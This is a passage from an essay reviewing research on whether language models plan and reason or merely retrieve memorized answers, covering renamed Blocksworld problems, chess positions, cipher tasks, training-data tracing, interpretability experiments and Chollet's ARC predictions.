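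| Model | Problems | Plain | Renamed | Renamed score as a share of plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with an example | Blocksworld | 34.3% | 4.3% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Blocksworld | 62.6% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | Blocksworld, 40 easier problems | 67.5% | 40.0% | 59% |
| o1-preview, misleading names | Blocksworld | 97.8% | 52.8% | 54% |
| o1-preview, random strings | Blocksworld | 97.8% | 37.3% | 38% |
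| DeepSeek R1 | Eight types | 43.6% | 25.8% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | Eight types | 56.9% | 42.2% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Eight types | 43.1% | 40.6% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | Logistics | 49.3% | 7.3% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logistics | 96.8% | 97.5% | 101% |

The studies used different problems and prompts, so only the last column is worth comparing between them, and only loosely. It shows no steady trend over time, but it refutes the general claim that language models can plan only when they recognize the names. PlanBench's renamed problems might have been in Gemini 3 Flash's training data, but the problems that Corrêa and colleagues generated were almost certainly not in Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

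A defender could still say that Gemini retrieved the structure and ignored the names. That reply predicts that Gemini should do much worse on types of problem that nobody had published before its training. If it did equally well on those, the defender would need to explain what it had retrieved.

### What a partial loss of accuracy shows

The scores of GPT-4 and Llama are easy to interpret because the models lost almost all their accuracy after the renaming. o1-preview kept about half of its accuracy, which people who think it reasons can cite as evidence, while those who think it retrieves can cite the loss. The result doesn't favor either view unless one side predicted beforehand how large the loss would be.

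A model that uses a general procedure can also lose accuracy when names are changed, if it carries out the procedure imperfectly. Suppose a model uses the same procedure for familiar and strange names, but makes a mistake on 0.5% of moves with familiar names and 3% with strange ones. If a plan takes n moves and one mistake ruins it, the chance of success is 0.995ⁿ with familiar names and 0.97ⁿ with strange ones. For a plan of 20 moves, that is 90% against 54%.

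Debnath and colleagues explain Qwen's losses in a similar way. Ordinary names help a reader keep track of what each move does, so renaming makes a problem harder to interpret even though its solution stays the same. Qwen never refused a problem, and its additional failures came from badly formed or illegal moves. A chess player who had to call the bishop a "rook" and the rook a "pawn" would also make more mistakes, but those mistakes wouldn't show that the player had only memorized games.

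The two explanations differ on how much renaming should lower accuracy on short plans. If the model makes more mistakes per move, renaming should lower accuracy a little on short plans and a lot on long ones. With the error rates above, a model would keep 88% of its accuracy on plans of 5 moves but only 36% on plans of 40. If the model retrieves whole plans by their wording, renaming should ruin accuracy on short plans too. Llama's near-zero score on problems with at most five blocks fits retrieval better.

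The idea that mistakes simply add up can also fail a test. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 110 longer Blocksworld problems, which used the ordinary names and took 20 to 40 moves. It solved 23.6%. Even if every problem in the original set had taken only two moves, its score of 97.8% on that set would imply mistakes on about 1.1% of moves. At that rate, the model should have solved 64% of problems with 40 moves. So either it made more mistakes per move on larger problems, or something else stopped it. Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had limited how much reasoning the preview could write.

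A useful prediction can give a range instead of an exact figure, such as a score under 5% on renamed problems, or at least nine-tenths of the score on the original problems. A deflationist who expects a result in between has to say which renamed problems the model will still solve and why.

### Chess positions from familiar to random

Chess allows researchers to vary familiarity in steps, because public databases show which positions come up often. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested models on 500 familiar, 500 intermediate and 500 unfamiliar positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. They created the intermediate positions by playing ten random moves for each side from the starting position, and discarded any that were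 in the database. They created the unfamiliar positions by placing the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. A chess engine then calculated how much worse the move made the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. The best move loses nothing, the maximum loss is 1,000, and an illegal move also counts as a loss of 1,000. The table shows the results for two recent models at their lowest reasoning settings.

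| Model and measure | Familiar | Intermediate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 followed the same pattern. With little or no reasoning, none of them chose better moves in the random positions than a program that picks legal moves at random, even when Pleiss and colleagues excluded the models' illegal moves. A retrieval account predicts this kind of complete collapse.

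The random positions may also be harder, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge. They ran the same test on Leela Chess Zero, a program trained only on games it played against itself. Its average loss was almost 14 times as large on one kind of position as on another (53.7 versus 3.9). GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost about 16 times as much in random positions as in familiar ones. The ratios are similar, although Leela played far better throughout. But random positions are unlike Leela's training games too, so its results don't separate the effect of difficulty from that of unfamiliarity either.

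Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. That seems right, with two reservations. They counted answers without a readable move as illegal, and these made up 14.4% of Claude's answers, or nearly half of those counted as illegal. They also described the board in only one way, and a scattered position may be harder to read from a line of text.

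When GPT-5 did a moderate amount of reasoning, its average loss fell from about 51 to 12 in familiar positions and from about 846 to 299 in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues stress that the ratio of random to familiar loss grew from about 16 to 25, and suggest that reasoning mostly helps a model use what it has memorized. But the difference between the two losses shrank from about 795 to 287. Whether reasoning widened or narrowed the gap therefore depends on the measure, which is a good reason to choose one before running the test. It is also unclear what memorized material would cut the loss by 65% in positions that Pleiss and colleagues designed to resemble nothing in the training data.

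### Predictions from next-word training

Explanations that appeal to a model's origin often fit any result. McCoy and colleagues also started from the origin, but worked out what it implied before testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They treat GPT-4 as a next-word predictor that people happen to use for other tasks, and expect its mistakes to reflect this. Their account is only mildly deflationary. They claim that some tasks are harder for such a system than others, but explicitly do not claim that it can't do them.

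They made three predictions:

- Models will do better on common tasks than on rare tasks of the same complexity.
- Models will do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with probability.
- The probability of the input will matter too, but less than the probability of the answer.

The argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule. A language model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

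P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor says how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second says how common that answer is as text. A cipher has only one correct decoding. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every other candidate and the second wouldn't matter. But suppose it is slightly unsure and gives the right word 0.9 for fit and a wrong word 0.1. If the wrong word is 100 times as common, the products are in the ratio 0.9 to 10, and the model will prefer the wrong word with a probability of about 92%. (McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models actually do this calculation, only that their behavior should resemble it.)

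To test this, they used rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet and that people often use online to hide spoilers. They took ordinary sentences from news articles, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones, then shuffled the result to get sentences such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes were often fluent. With a rarer cipher that shifts letters 12 places, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

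Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. It got 42% right when translating into the usual version of Pig Latin and 23% with a rare version. When it encoded sentences in rot-13, so that the input varied in probability, it got 21% right for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones. The input's probability therefore had a smaller effect than the output's, as predicted, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant effect of input probability.

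These results count against two simple accounts of GPT-4. If it decoded by shifting each letter and made no mistakes, shuffling the words wouldn't have mattered. If it could only reproduce stored sentences, it would have decoded none of the shuffled ones, because they almost certainly appear nowhere in its training text. McCoy and colleagues predicted the direction of each effect but not its size. Still, the idea of a general decoding procedure gives no reason to expect these effects, so the predictions had a real chance of being wrong.

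McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. This is weaker support than the original result, because they had said beforehand that o1's training in reasoning might remove the effect and that its training in next-word prediction might preserve it, so they could have explained either outcome.

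With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tasks were now too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with the letter i, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It also decoded rot-13 better than the rarer 12-place cipher when the sentences were less probable. Making the tasks harder was a fair check, not a way to force the desired answer, because the 2023 paper had already said that the effects would appear only where models make mistakes.

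That condition also limits the theory, because it predicts nothing about the accuracy of a model that makes no mistakes. For such a model, the amount of reasoning it writes may be more informative. o1 was almost as accurate at forming acronyms from the second letters of words as from the first (99.9% versus 100%), but it used far more tokens. It also used far more tokens for the rarer cipher, but in each of the other three pairs of tasks it used almost the same number for both.

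*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes a small test of another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The model decoded a message in a similar cipher, though its output repeatedly expressed doubt about the answer because the result "does not make sense in English". It failed to encode a message with a shift of three letters, even though its intermediate steps were correct. McCoy and colleagues would expect this difference, because decoding normally produces English while encoding produces gibberish. A few examples can't establish how common the difference is.

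### What a human baseline changes

People also guess the more likely word when they read smudged handwriting. McCoy and colleagues didn't compare their models with people, because they wanted to study language models on their own terms. That is reasonable for studying when models fail, but anyone who cites these failures to show that models match patterns while people reason needs to know how people do on the same tasks.

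Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 142 people and 46 language models on short questions about everyday cause and effect. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the participant must say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The coffee isn't on the stove, so the expected answer is "colder", and 79% of people chose it. When the question was about stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% chose "colder".

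People answered 71% of the questions correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma 4 12B, a small model from Google, answered 61% correctly and tended to find the same kinds of question difficult as people did, with a correlation of 0.89 between their results across the kinds. A second group of 70 people often repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention alone doesn't explain the errors.

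Some of these errors may be sensible readings of an odd question. People usually mention a stove for a reason, so a listener who hears about stew and a stove may assume that someone is heating the stew. A model could be making the same assumption, so if we excuse people's errors for this reason, we should also excuse the model's.

By the logic of the altered task, replacing coffee with stew should make no difference to anyone who reasons from a general understanding of heat, but it made a large difference to people. A deflationist can conclude, as Studdiford and Lupyan do, that people also match patterns in everyday situations, but then "just pattern matching" no longer describes how models fall short of people. Or the deflationist can predict that models will lose more accuracy than people after the same change. Testing that prediction requires a human score for each altered task.

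Chess would be a good place to add a human baseline. Pleiss and colleagues didn't have one, but they cite evidence that people don't break the rules more often in unfamiliar positions. Researchers could give experienced players the same random positions in the same one-line notation. If the players almost never made illegal moves, the failure would be specific to the models, but if they often did, the notation would be a likely cause.

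The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's study create a different problem for deflationists. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and both avoided many of the mistakes that people made. For these two models, the prediction that irrelevant details would mislead models more than people was wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they couldn't inspect how the strongest models work, but they think the simplest explanation is that these models are better at matching patterns and no more abstract in their reasoning. They may be right, but if pattern matching explains both why Gemma made its mistakes and why GPT-5.2 didn't make them, accuracy on these questions can't test whether a model is matching patterns.

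## Testing a model whose data and weights are open

When a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search it for "something similar" to an answer, so skeptics no longer have to guess whether it was there. When the developer also publishes the weights, researchers can change the model's internal states and see how its answers change. The narrow claim that a model finds stored answers can be tested both ways. If it is true, the search should turn up a few documents that contain the answer and account for it, and changing the internal states should reveal no intermediate steps.

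### Searching the whole corpus

*OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches all the training data of OLMo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2. The training data for the 32-billion-parameter model contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, the tool can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps.

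OLMoTrace highlights the parts of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls these maximal matching spans, meaning runs of tokens that occur in the corpus and aren't part of a longer run that does. It also describes the infini-gram model, which uses the same kind of index to predict text:

P(next token w) = count(s followed by w) / count(s),

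where s is the longest ending of the text so far that occurs anywhere in the corpus. If the text is "the keys to the cabinet" and the corpus contains "to the cabinet" but nothing longer, the model counts which tokens followed "to the cabinet". This is a working version of the table of counts with which Kambhampati's account begins, except that it shortens the text whenever the table has no entry.

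Exact search can err in both directions. Any fluent answer contains common phrases that match thousands of documents by chance. A similar tool in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) therefore keeps only the rarest matches, ten for a 200-token answer. The paper also points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, which can create a passage that occurs nowhere in the corpus. If one document contains "the cat sat on" and another "sat on the mat", the merged match is "the cat sat on the mat".

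Exact search can also miss a source that differs slightly from the answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after renaming variables and other identifiers. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below another method at ranking the true source first or near the top.

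A long, rare match between a model's output and its training data is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of such a match is evidence only against the claim that the model reproduced stored text.

### Tasks that follow the corpus

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, used a looser measure. They collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its correct answer, and counted how many training documents contained both. In a translation task, a pair might be a French phrase and its English equivalent. They then checked whether a model gave higher probabilities to answer phrases that appeared more often with the question phrase in the training data.

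Most of their results come from Pythia, a family of open models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on about 207 billion tokens. They first checked that the test questions shared no long phrases with the training data, which makes simple contamination unlikely.

| Task | Do the model's probabilities follow the counts? | What changes in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Yes, most strongly | The link grows stronger |
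| Exam questions that need knowledge | Yes, but less strongly | The link weakens |
| Exam questions that need reasoning | Usually less than for knowledge | The link weakens |
| Translation | No significant link | The models produce more phrase pairs that no training document contains |
| School math problems | No significant link | The models' rankings disagree more with the counts |

Even for trivia, the link is modest. The rank correlation was a little over 0.35 on one version of the measure, which means the counts account for only about an eighth of the variation in the model's ranking.

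Wang and colleagues also compared the models with the infini-gram model. On trivia and exam questions, larger models agreed with it less. If training literally compressed a table of counts, we would expect larger models to reproduce the table more faithfully, so this result is evidence against that claim. But people who call a model a compressed table haven't said that they mean the infini-gram model's table.

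Wang and colleagues had committed to the mixed view that models memorize for knowledge tasks and generalize for reasoning tasks. The results broadly agree, but their definition makes generalization too easy to find. They define it as the opposite of memorization, so a model whose probabilities are unrelated to the counts is generalizing, even if it is only guessing. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the math problems, so the lack of correlation may show only that they couldn't do them. Translation is better evidence of generalization, because larger models translated better while producing more new phrase pairs.

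Once the models were large enough, performance on all four tasks also tended to rise with the number of matching phrase pairs. A skeptic can read this as retrieval, since a model should more easily recall what it has seen often. Wang and colleagues point out that it also fits generalization, because more relevant text gives a model more chances to learn a skill.

Their account led to one prediction that could easily have failed. If trivia depends on memory and math on generalization, instructions that resemble the training text should help with trivia and hurt with math. To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions to be more or less like the corpus. One OLMo model answered 29% of trivia questions correctly with the more familiar wording and 10% with the less familiar wording, but one Pythia model barely improved (23.5% against 23.2%). The math scores all moved in the predicted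 direction, but never by more than 1.6 percentage points. The comparison also seems to rest on one pair of prompts per task, so some other difference in wording could explain the results.

### How influence functions work

A correlation with the corpus doesn't show that particular documents produced an answer. The direct test would be to delete a document, train the model again and compare the answers, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model for every document. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

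I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x).

Here L(x) is the model's prediction error on document x, and f is the quantity the researchers want to explain, such as the log-probability of an answer. As in Domingos's theorem, ∇ lists the effect of a small change in each weight. H describes how the total training error curves around the trained weights. The term −H⁻¹∇L(x) is how the weights would shift if x counted slightly more in training. Multiplying this shift by ∇f gives the resulting change in f.

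For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and training sets it to the average of 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, which is 5. If the error on each number is half its squared distance from the weight, H equals 1 and the influence of the 10 on the weight is 10 − 5 = 5. Each number makes up a fifth of the data, so the formula estimates that removing the 10 would lower the weight by 1. The average actually falls by 1.25, to 3.75. With more numbers, the estimate would usually be closer.

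For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also gives every document a score for every answer, whether the model computed the answer or remembered it, so only the pattern of scores can favor one account over another.

### Retrieving answers and retrieving procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The training data are proprietary, but Ruis did the work while at Cohere. For each model, the researchers scored 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) for their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved slopes of lines,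 simple equations and two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7.

The paper describes what each strategy should look like before it gives the results. A model that retrieves answers should depend heavily on a few documents that contain them, while a model that generalizes should depend slightly on many documents. If it generalizes, the same documents should also matter for many questions of the same kind.

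For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to slope questions with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such overlap, and control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning mostly showed none either.

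Many of the influential documents showed how to solve the problem. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. One document contained a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line.

The zero for the larger model is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample may have contained few answers that could rank highly. The model's reasoning questions were all about slopes and equations, and a search of part of the sample found answers to only three steps of such questions. The smaller model's sums are more informative, because for 13 of the 20 the sample contained answers to individual steps, in documents that didn't rank in the top 500.

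One result went against the contrast Ruis and colleagues had drawn. For the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top documents for reasoning questions than for factual ones. They suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it, so that recalling it draws on more documents. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result, which they admit may be noise.

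They also consider whether the models retrieved the reasoning answers from documents so rare that the sample missed them, but they think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers. A more serious problem for such sums seems to be that the answers are too common. If 7 − 4 = 3 appears in thousands of documents, removing any one of them will hardly affect the model, even if it memorized the answer from all of them. The analysis also leaves out the data that Cohere used for later training.

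The documents that most influence an answer may not state it. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that an influence method called TrackStar was worse than ordinary keyword search at finding documents that support a fact. It also describes more direct experiments, in which researchers removed or disguised mentions of particular people or things and retrained the models. This suppressed learning of facts about them, as a retrieval account predicts. But another study found that models could still recall some facts whose parts never appeared together in the data, perhaps by producing a typical answer or using related facts. So even factual recall, the best case for retrieval, doesn't always depend on the fact appearing in the training data.

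Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval". A deflationist can reply that the models retrieved a procedure and filled in the numbers, which Kambhampati's account allows. But if deflationists first expected stored answers and turn to stored procedures only when the answers don't appear, they have changed their claim.

The revised claim needs its own prediction, for example that a model will fail whenever its training data don't set out the procedure. A test could use problems whose solutions combine known procedures in a way that no training document does. This would be fairer than removing every explanation of slopes from the data and retraining the model, since a person who had never learned what a slope is would fail that test too.

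*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract, structured data before giving them ordinary text, code or mathematics, and reported that this improved later training in several domains. The abstract data didn't contain the facts the models learned later, so a retrieval account limited to stored answers gives no reason to expect the improvement. An account that includes stored procedures might give one, but only if its defender says which procedures should help with which tasks.

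### Changing a model's internal state

Open weights let researchers read a model's internal states, but those states are easy to misinterpret. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) separated 200 reasoning questions from 200 factual ones with 99.75% accuracy, using a single direction in a small model's internal states. A program that used only the words in the questions reached 96%, so the internal states may have reflected little more than vocabulary, rather than separate modes for reasoning and recall.

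As Millière and Buckner explain, finding information in a model doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the model's internal state and see whether the answer changes as predicted. In one experiment they cite, erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at choosing the right verb form.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) experimented on Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model's weights are not public, but the researchers had access to them because they worked at Anthropic, the model's developer. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model output "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the completion from a similar sentence.

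If the model identifies Texas as a step towards its answer, replacing its internal representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to Sacramento. There is no reason to expect this change if the model only recalls a memorized completion. Lindsey and colleagues made the swap, and the model answered "Sacramento".

They also found signs of a shortcut working alongside the two steps, so predicting only a memorized completion, or only two-step reasoning, would have been wrong. A deflationist can still call the process two retrievals in a row, but then has to accept that a model can combine retrieved facts to answer a question.

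To find the representation of Texas, Lindsey and colleagues built a simplified copy of part of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept. The copy is imperfect, so they tested its predictions on the original. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The experiments can therefore show that a model sometimes works in steps, but not how often.

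### Arithmetic with many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or with memorized answers. They studied four open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for each number up to 1,000. Using a method called activation patching, they gave a model "226 − 68 =" but replaced one component's output with the output it had produced for "21 + 17 =". If 158 became less likely and 38 more likely, that component mattered for the calculation.

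Nikankin and colleagues found a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a particular task, that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on their measure. For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were mainly responsible for producing the answer. They matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, or heuristics. For example, one neuron responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range.

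Several rules together can give the answer, though no single rule does. Suppose one rule favors results from 150 to 180, another favors results ending in 8, and a third favors results below 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. Nikankin and colleagues call such a set of rules a "bag of heuristics".

They predicted that switching off the neurons for one rule would hurt accuracy more on problems that fit the rule than on problems that don't, and on average it did. Accuracy on the problems that fit started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. If the model were just looking up separately stored answers in a table, there would be no reason to expect the damage to follow such rules.

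The paper's findings can easily be used to support either side. Its abstract says that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", while its conclusion describes the mechanism as "a combination of many memorized rules". A skeptic can cite the second phrase as evidence of retrieval, and an opponent can answer that a rule covering thousands of problems is a generalization. Neither side had predicted this result, since the paper tested whether the models used an algorithm or memorized answers and found something in between.

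The network that learned clock addition also combined partial scores, but used a single formula for every pair of numbers. A bag of heuristics may need new rules for larger numbers, while a digit-by-digit algorithm doesn't, so a skeptic could predict how accuracy will fall as the numbers grow. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

Nikankin and colleagues' account explains the models' successes better than their mistakes. The problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, which counts against the hypothesis that it fails when too few rules cover a problem. The neurons did support the correct answer slightly less strongly on the problems it got wrong, but this comes close to restating that it got them wrong. The researchers also defined the types of rule after looking at the neurons,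 and they acknowledge that people may see familiar patterns where the model uses others.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying the 1, which doesn't match the two paths they found.

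Lindsey and colleagues use the term "lookup table" for the features that link numbers ending in 6 and 9 to a sum ending in 5. A table for single digits needs only 100 entries, compared with 10,000 for all pairs of numbers up to 99, and the model used the same entry in very different texts, so the term is less of a concession to the deflationist than it sounds. One of these texts was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

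This result counts against the view that the model finds its answers by matching the wording of a problem, because a sum and a bibliography share almost no wording. It is compatible with the view that the model retrieves basic facts about addition and calculates with them. Lindsey and colleagues had labeled the features before they measured the swaps' effects, so their own account made a prediction that could have failed. No one in the wider dispute had predicted whether a model would add along parallel paths.

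### Memorized mistakes

Many arguments about retrieval assume that a model either remembers an answer or computes it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by making small transformers memorize mistakes. They trained one model on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers and gave 5% of the sums random wrong answers, such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108 instead of 7564. No rule of addition produces those answers, so the model could learn them only by memorizing them.

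The model learned to add first. By training step 4,000, it gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, even though its training data contained only wrong answers to them. It began to memorize the wrong answers after step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

Du and colleagues set out two hypotheses about how it did both. If the model switched to a separate memory for the corrupted sums, its internal states should contain no trace of the correct answers. If it computed the correct answer and then overrode it, that answer should be detectable partway through the network. At the second-to-last layer, the researchers could read off the correct first digit for about half the corrupted sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. At the final layer, the memorized digit had almost completely replaced the correct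 one.

Du and colleagues tested whether the memories depended on the computation in a model that answered questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model has to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, to answer correctly, but not to repeat a memorized wrong answer. Yet when they erased the information about Drew from its internal states, the model also became much worse at repeating memorized wrong answers, though the damage was milder than for correct answers to new questions.

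In the addition model, the model memorized wrong answers by slightly altering neurons it already used to add. For 3536 + 4028, one neuron's activity fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its pattern across other sums stayed much the same. When the researchers restored higher-layer neurons to their activity before memorization, the model reproduced far fewer of the wrong answers but added new numbers perfectly.

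This experiment is a stricter test of a look-up account than most. If a model stores each exception as a direct link from question to answer, erasing a step that the link doesn't need shouldn't affect the answer. Du and colleagues stated this kind of prediction for the look-up hypothesis, and it failed in their models. On this evidence, showing that a model has memorized an answer doesn't show that it lacks a general method, because the memory may depend on that method. Du and colleagues suggest that when a small change to a question disrupts the memory, the model may fall back on the answer it has computed. This would be one way a model could keep part of its accuracy on an altered task.

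These models had only four and eight layers and learned artificial tasks from scratch, so large models may store exceptions differently. None of the tracing and intervention experiments described here, including those by Du and colleagues, used reasoning models. A reasoning model can write down that Adam's mentor is Drew and read it back later, so erasing Drew from its internal states at one point might do much less damage.

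## Judging how an account responds to a surprising result

Reasoning models, which the tracing experiments left out, have produced many of the results that surprised deflationists. To find out whether deflationists then stretched their accounts, a reader has to compare what particular people said before and after each result. This takes four steps:

1. Write down what the account predicted, in its supporter's own words and with the date.
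2. If the prediction fails, name the assumption that the supporter blames.
3. Ask what the revised account rules out that the original didn't.
4. Come back later and see whether the new prediction came true.

An exception counts as part of the prediction only if a supporter announces it before the test. Adding one afterwards revises the account, so the supporter then has to make a new prediction. Instead of adding an exception, they can admit that they were wrong. This approach applies Lakatos's distinction between progressive and degenerating theories to individual replies, so one bad reply isn't enough to condemn an account.

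### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

Chollet's record is unusually easy to check because he also built a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids filled with up to ten symbols. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting and symmetry, and each one is new.

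In June 2024 Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that a language model fetches a stored program that fits the problem and fills in the new values, but can't put together a new program for an unfamiliar kind of problem. It should therefore do badly on ARC's grid puzzles. GPT-4o scored 5%, while average people scored about 85%. Chollet also rejected the explanation that models can't read grids as text, because models fine-tuned on some of the puzzles did well on small variations of them.

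Patel asked whether the biggest model in a year's time might reach 80%. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" and said that if it did, he would want to know how, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. He would change his mind about language models after "a critical mass of cases" in which one adapted to something truly new. That threshold is harder to identify than a score of 80% within a year.

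Chollet also concluded that ordinary language models fail because they don't learn while they work on a problem. He based this on a small model built by Jack Cole that scored 35%. Cole trained it on millions of generated puzzles, then trained it a little more on each test puzzle before it answered. Without that extra training, such a model scored 1% or 2%.

Six months later, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. If o3 counts as a language model, Chollet's skepticism was mistaken.

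In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way "never seen before in the GPT-family models". He could instead have used the exception he had announced, since OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles and ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training.

François Chollet gave up the assumption that models of this kind can only fetch stored programs. He kept the "memorize, fetch, apply" description for older models and suggested that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning while another model judges which are promising. He called this speculation, since nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 worked. The revision wasn't purely ad hoc, because he had said in June that models needed to adapt while answering.

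The post also made two new claims that could turn out to be wrong. The first was that more computing power alone would never have brought GPT-4 to these scores. The second was that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles due in 2025, even with a lot of computing power.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, reports the outcome for the second claim. The released o3 scored about 3% at its medium setting, while people averaged 60%, so the forecast was broadly right. However, the released version differed from the preview, and at the high setting it mostly failed to respond or ran out of time.

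The forecast is still weak evidence for Chollet's revised account, because he based it on early tests of the new puzzles. The account held that o3 had overcome the inability to combine what it knows into new programs, which was, if anything, a reason to expect a good score.

Later work on ARC-AGI-2 fits the account better. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in a public contest scored 24%. It describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a program for one puzzle. These systems also adapt during the test.

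### What changed with ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games. Players must discover the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all the games, but the best model scored 0.50%. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

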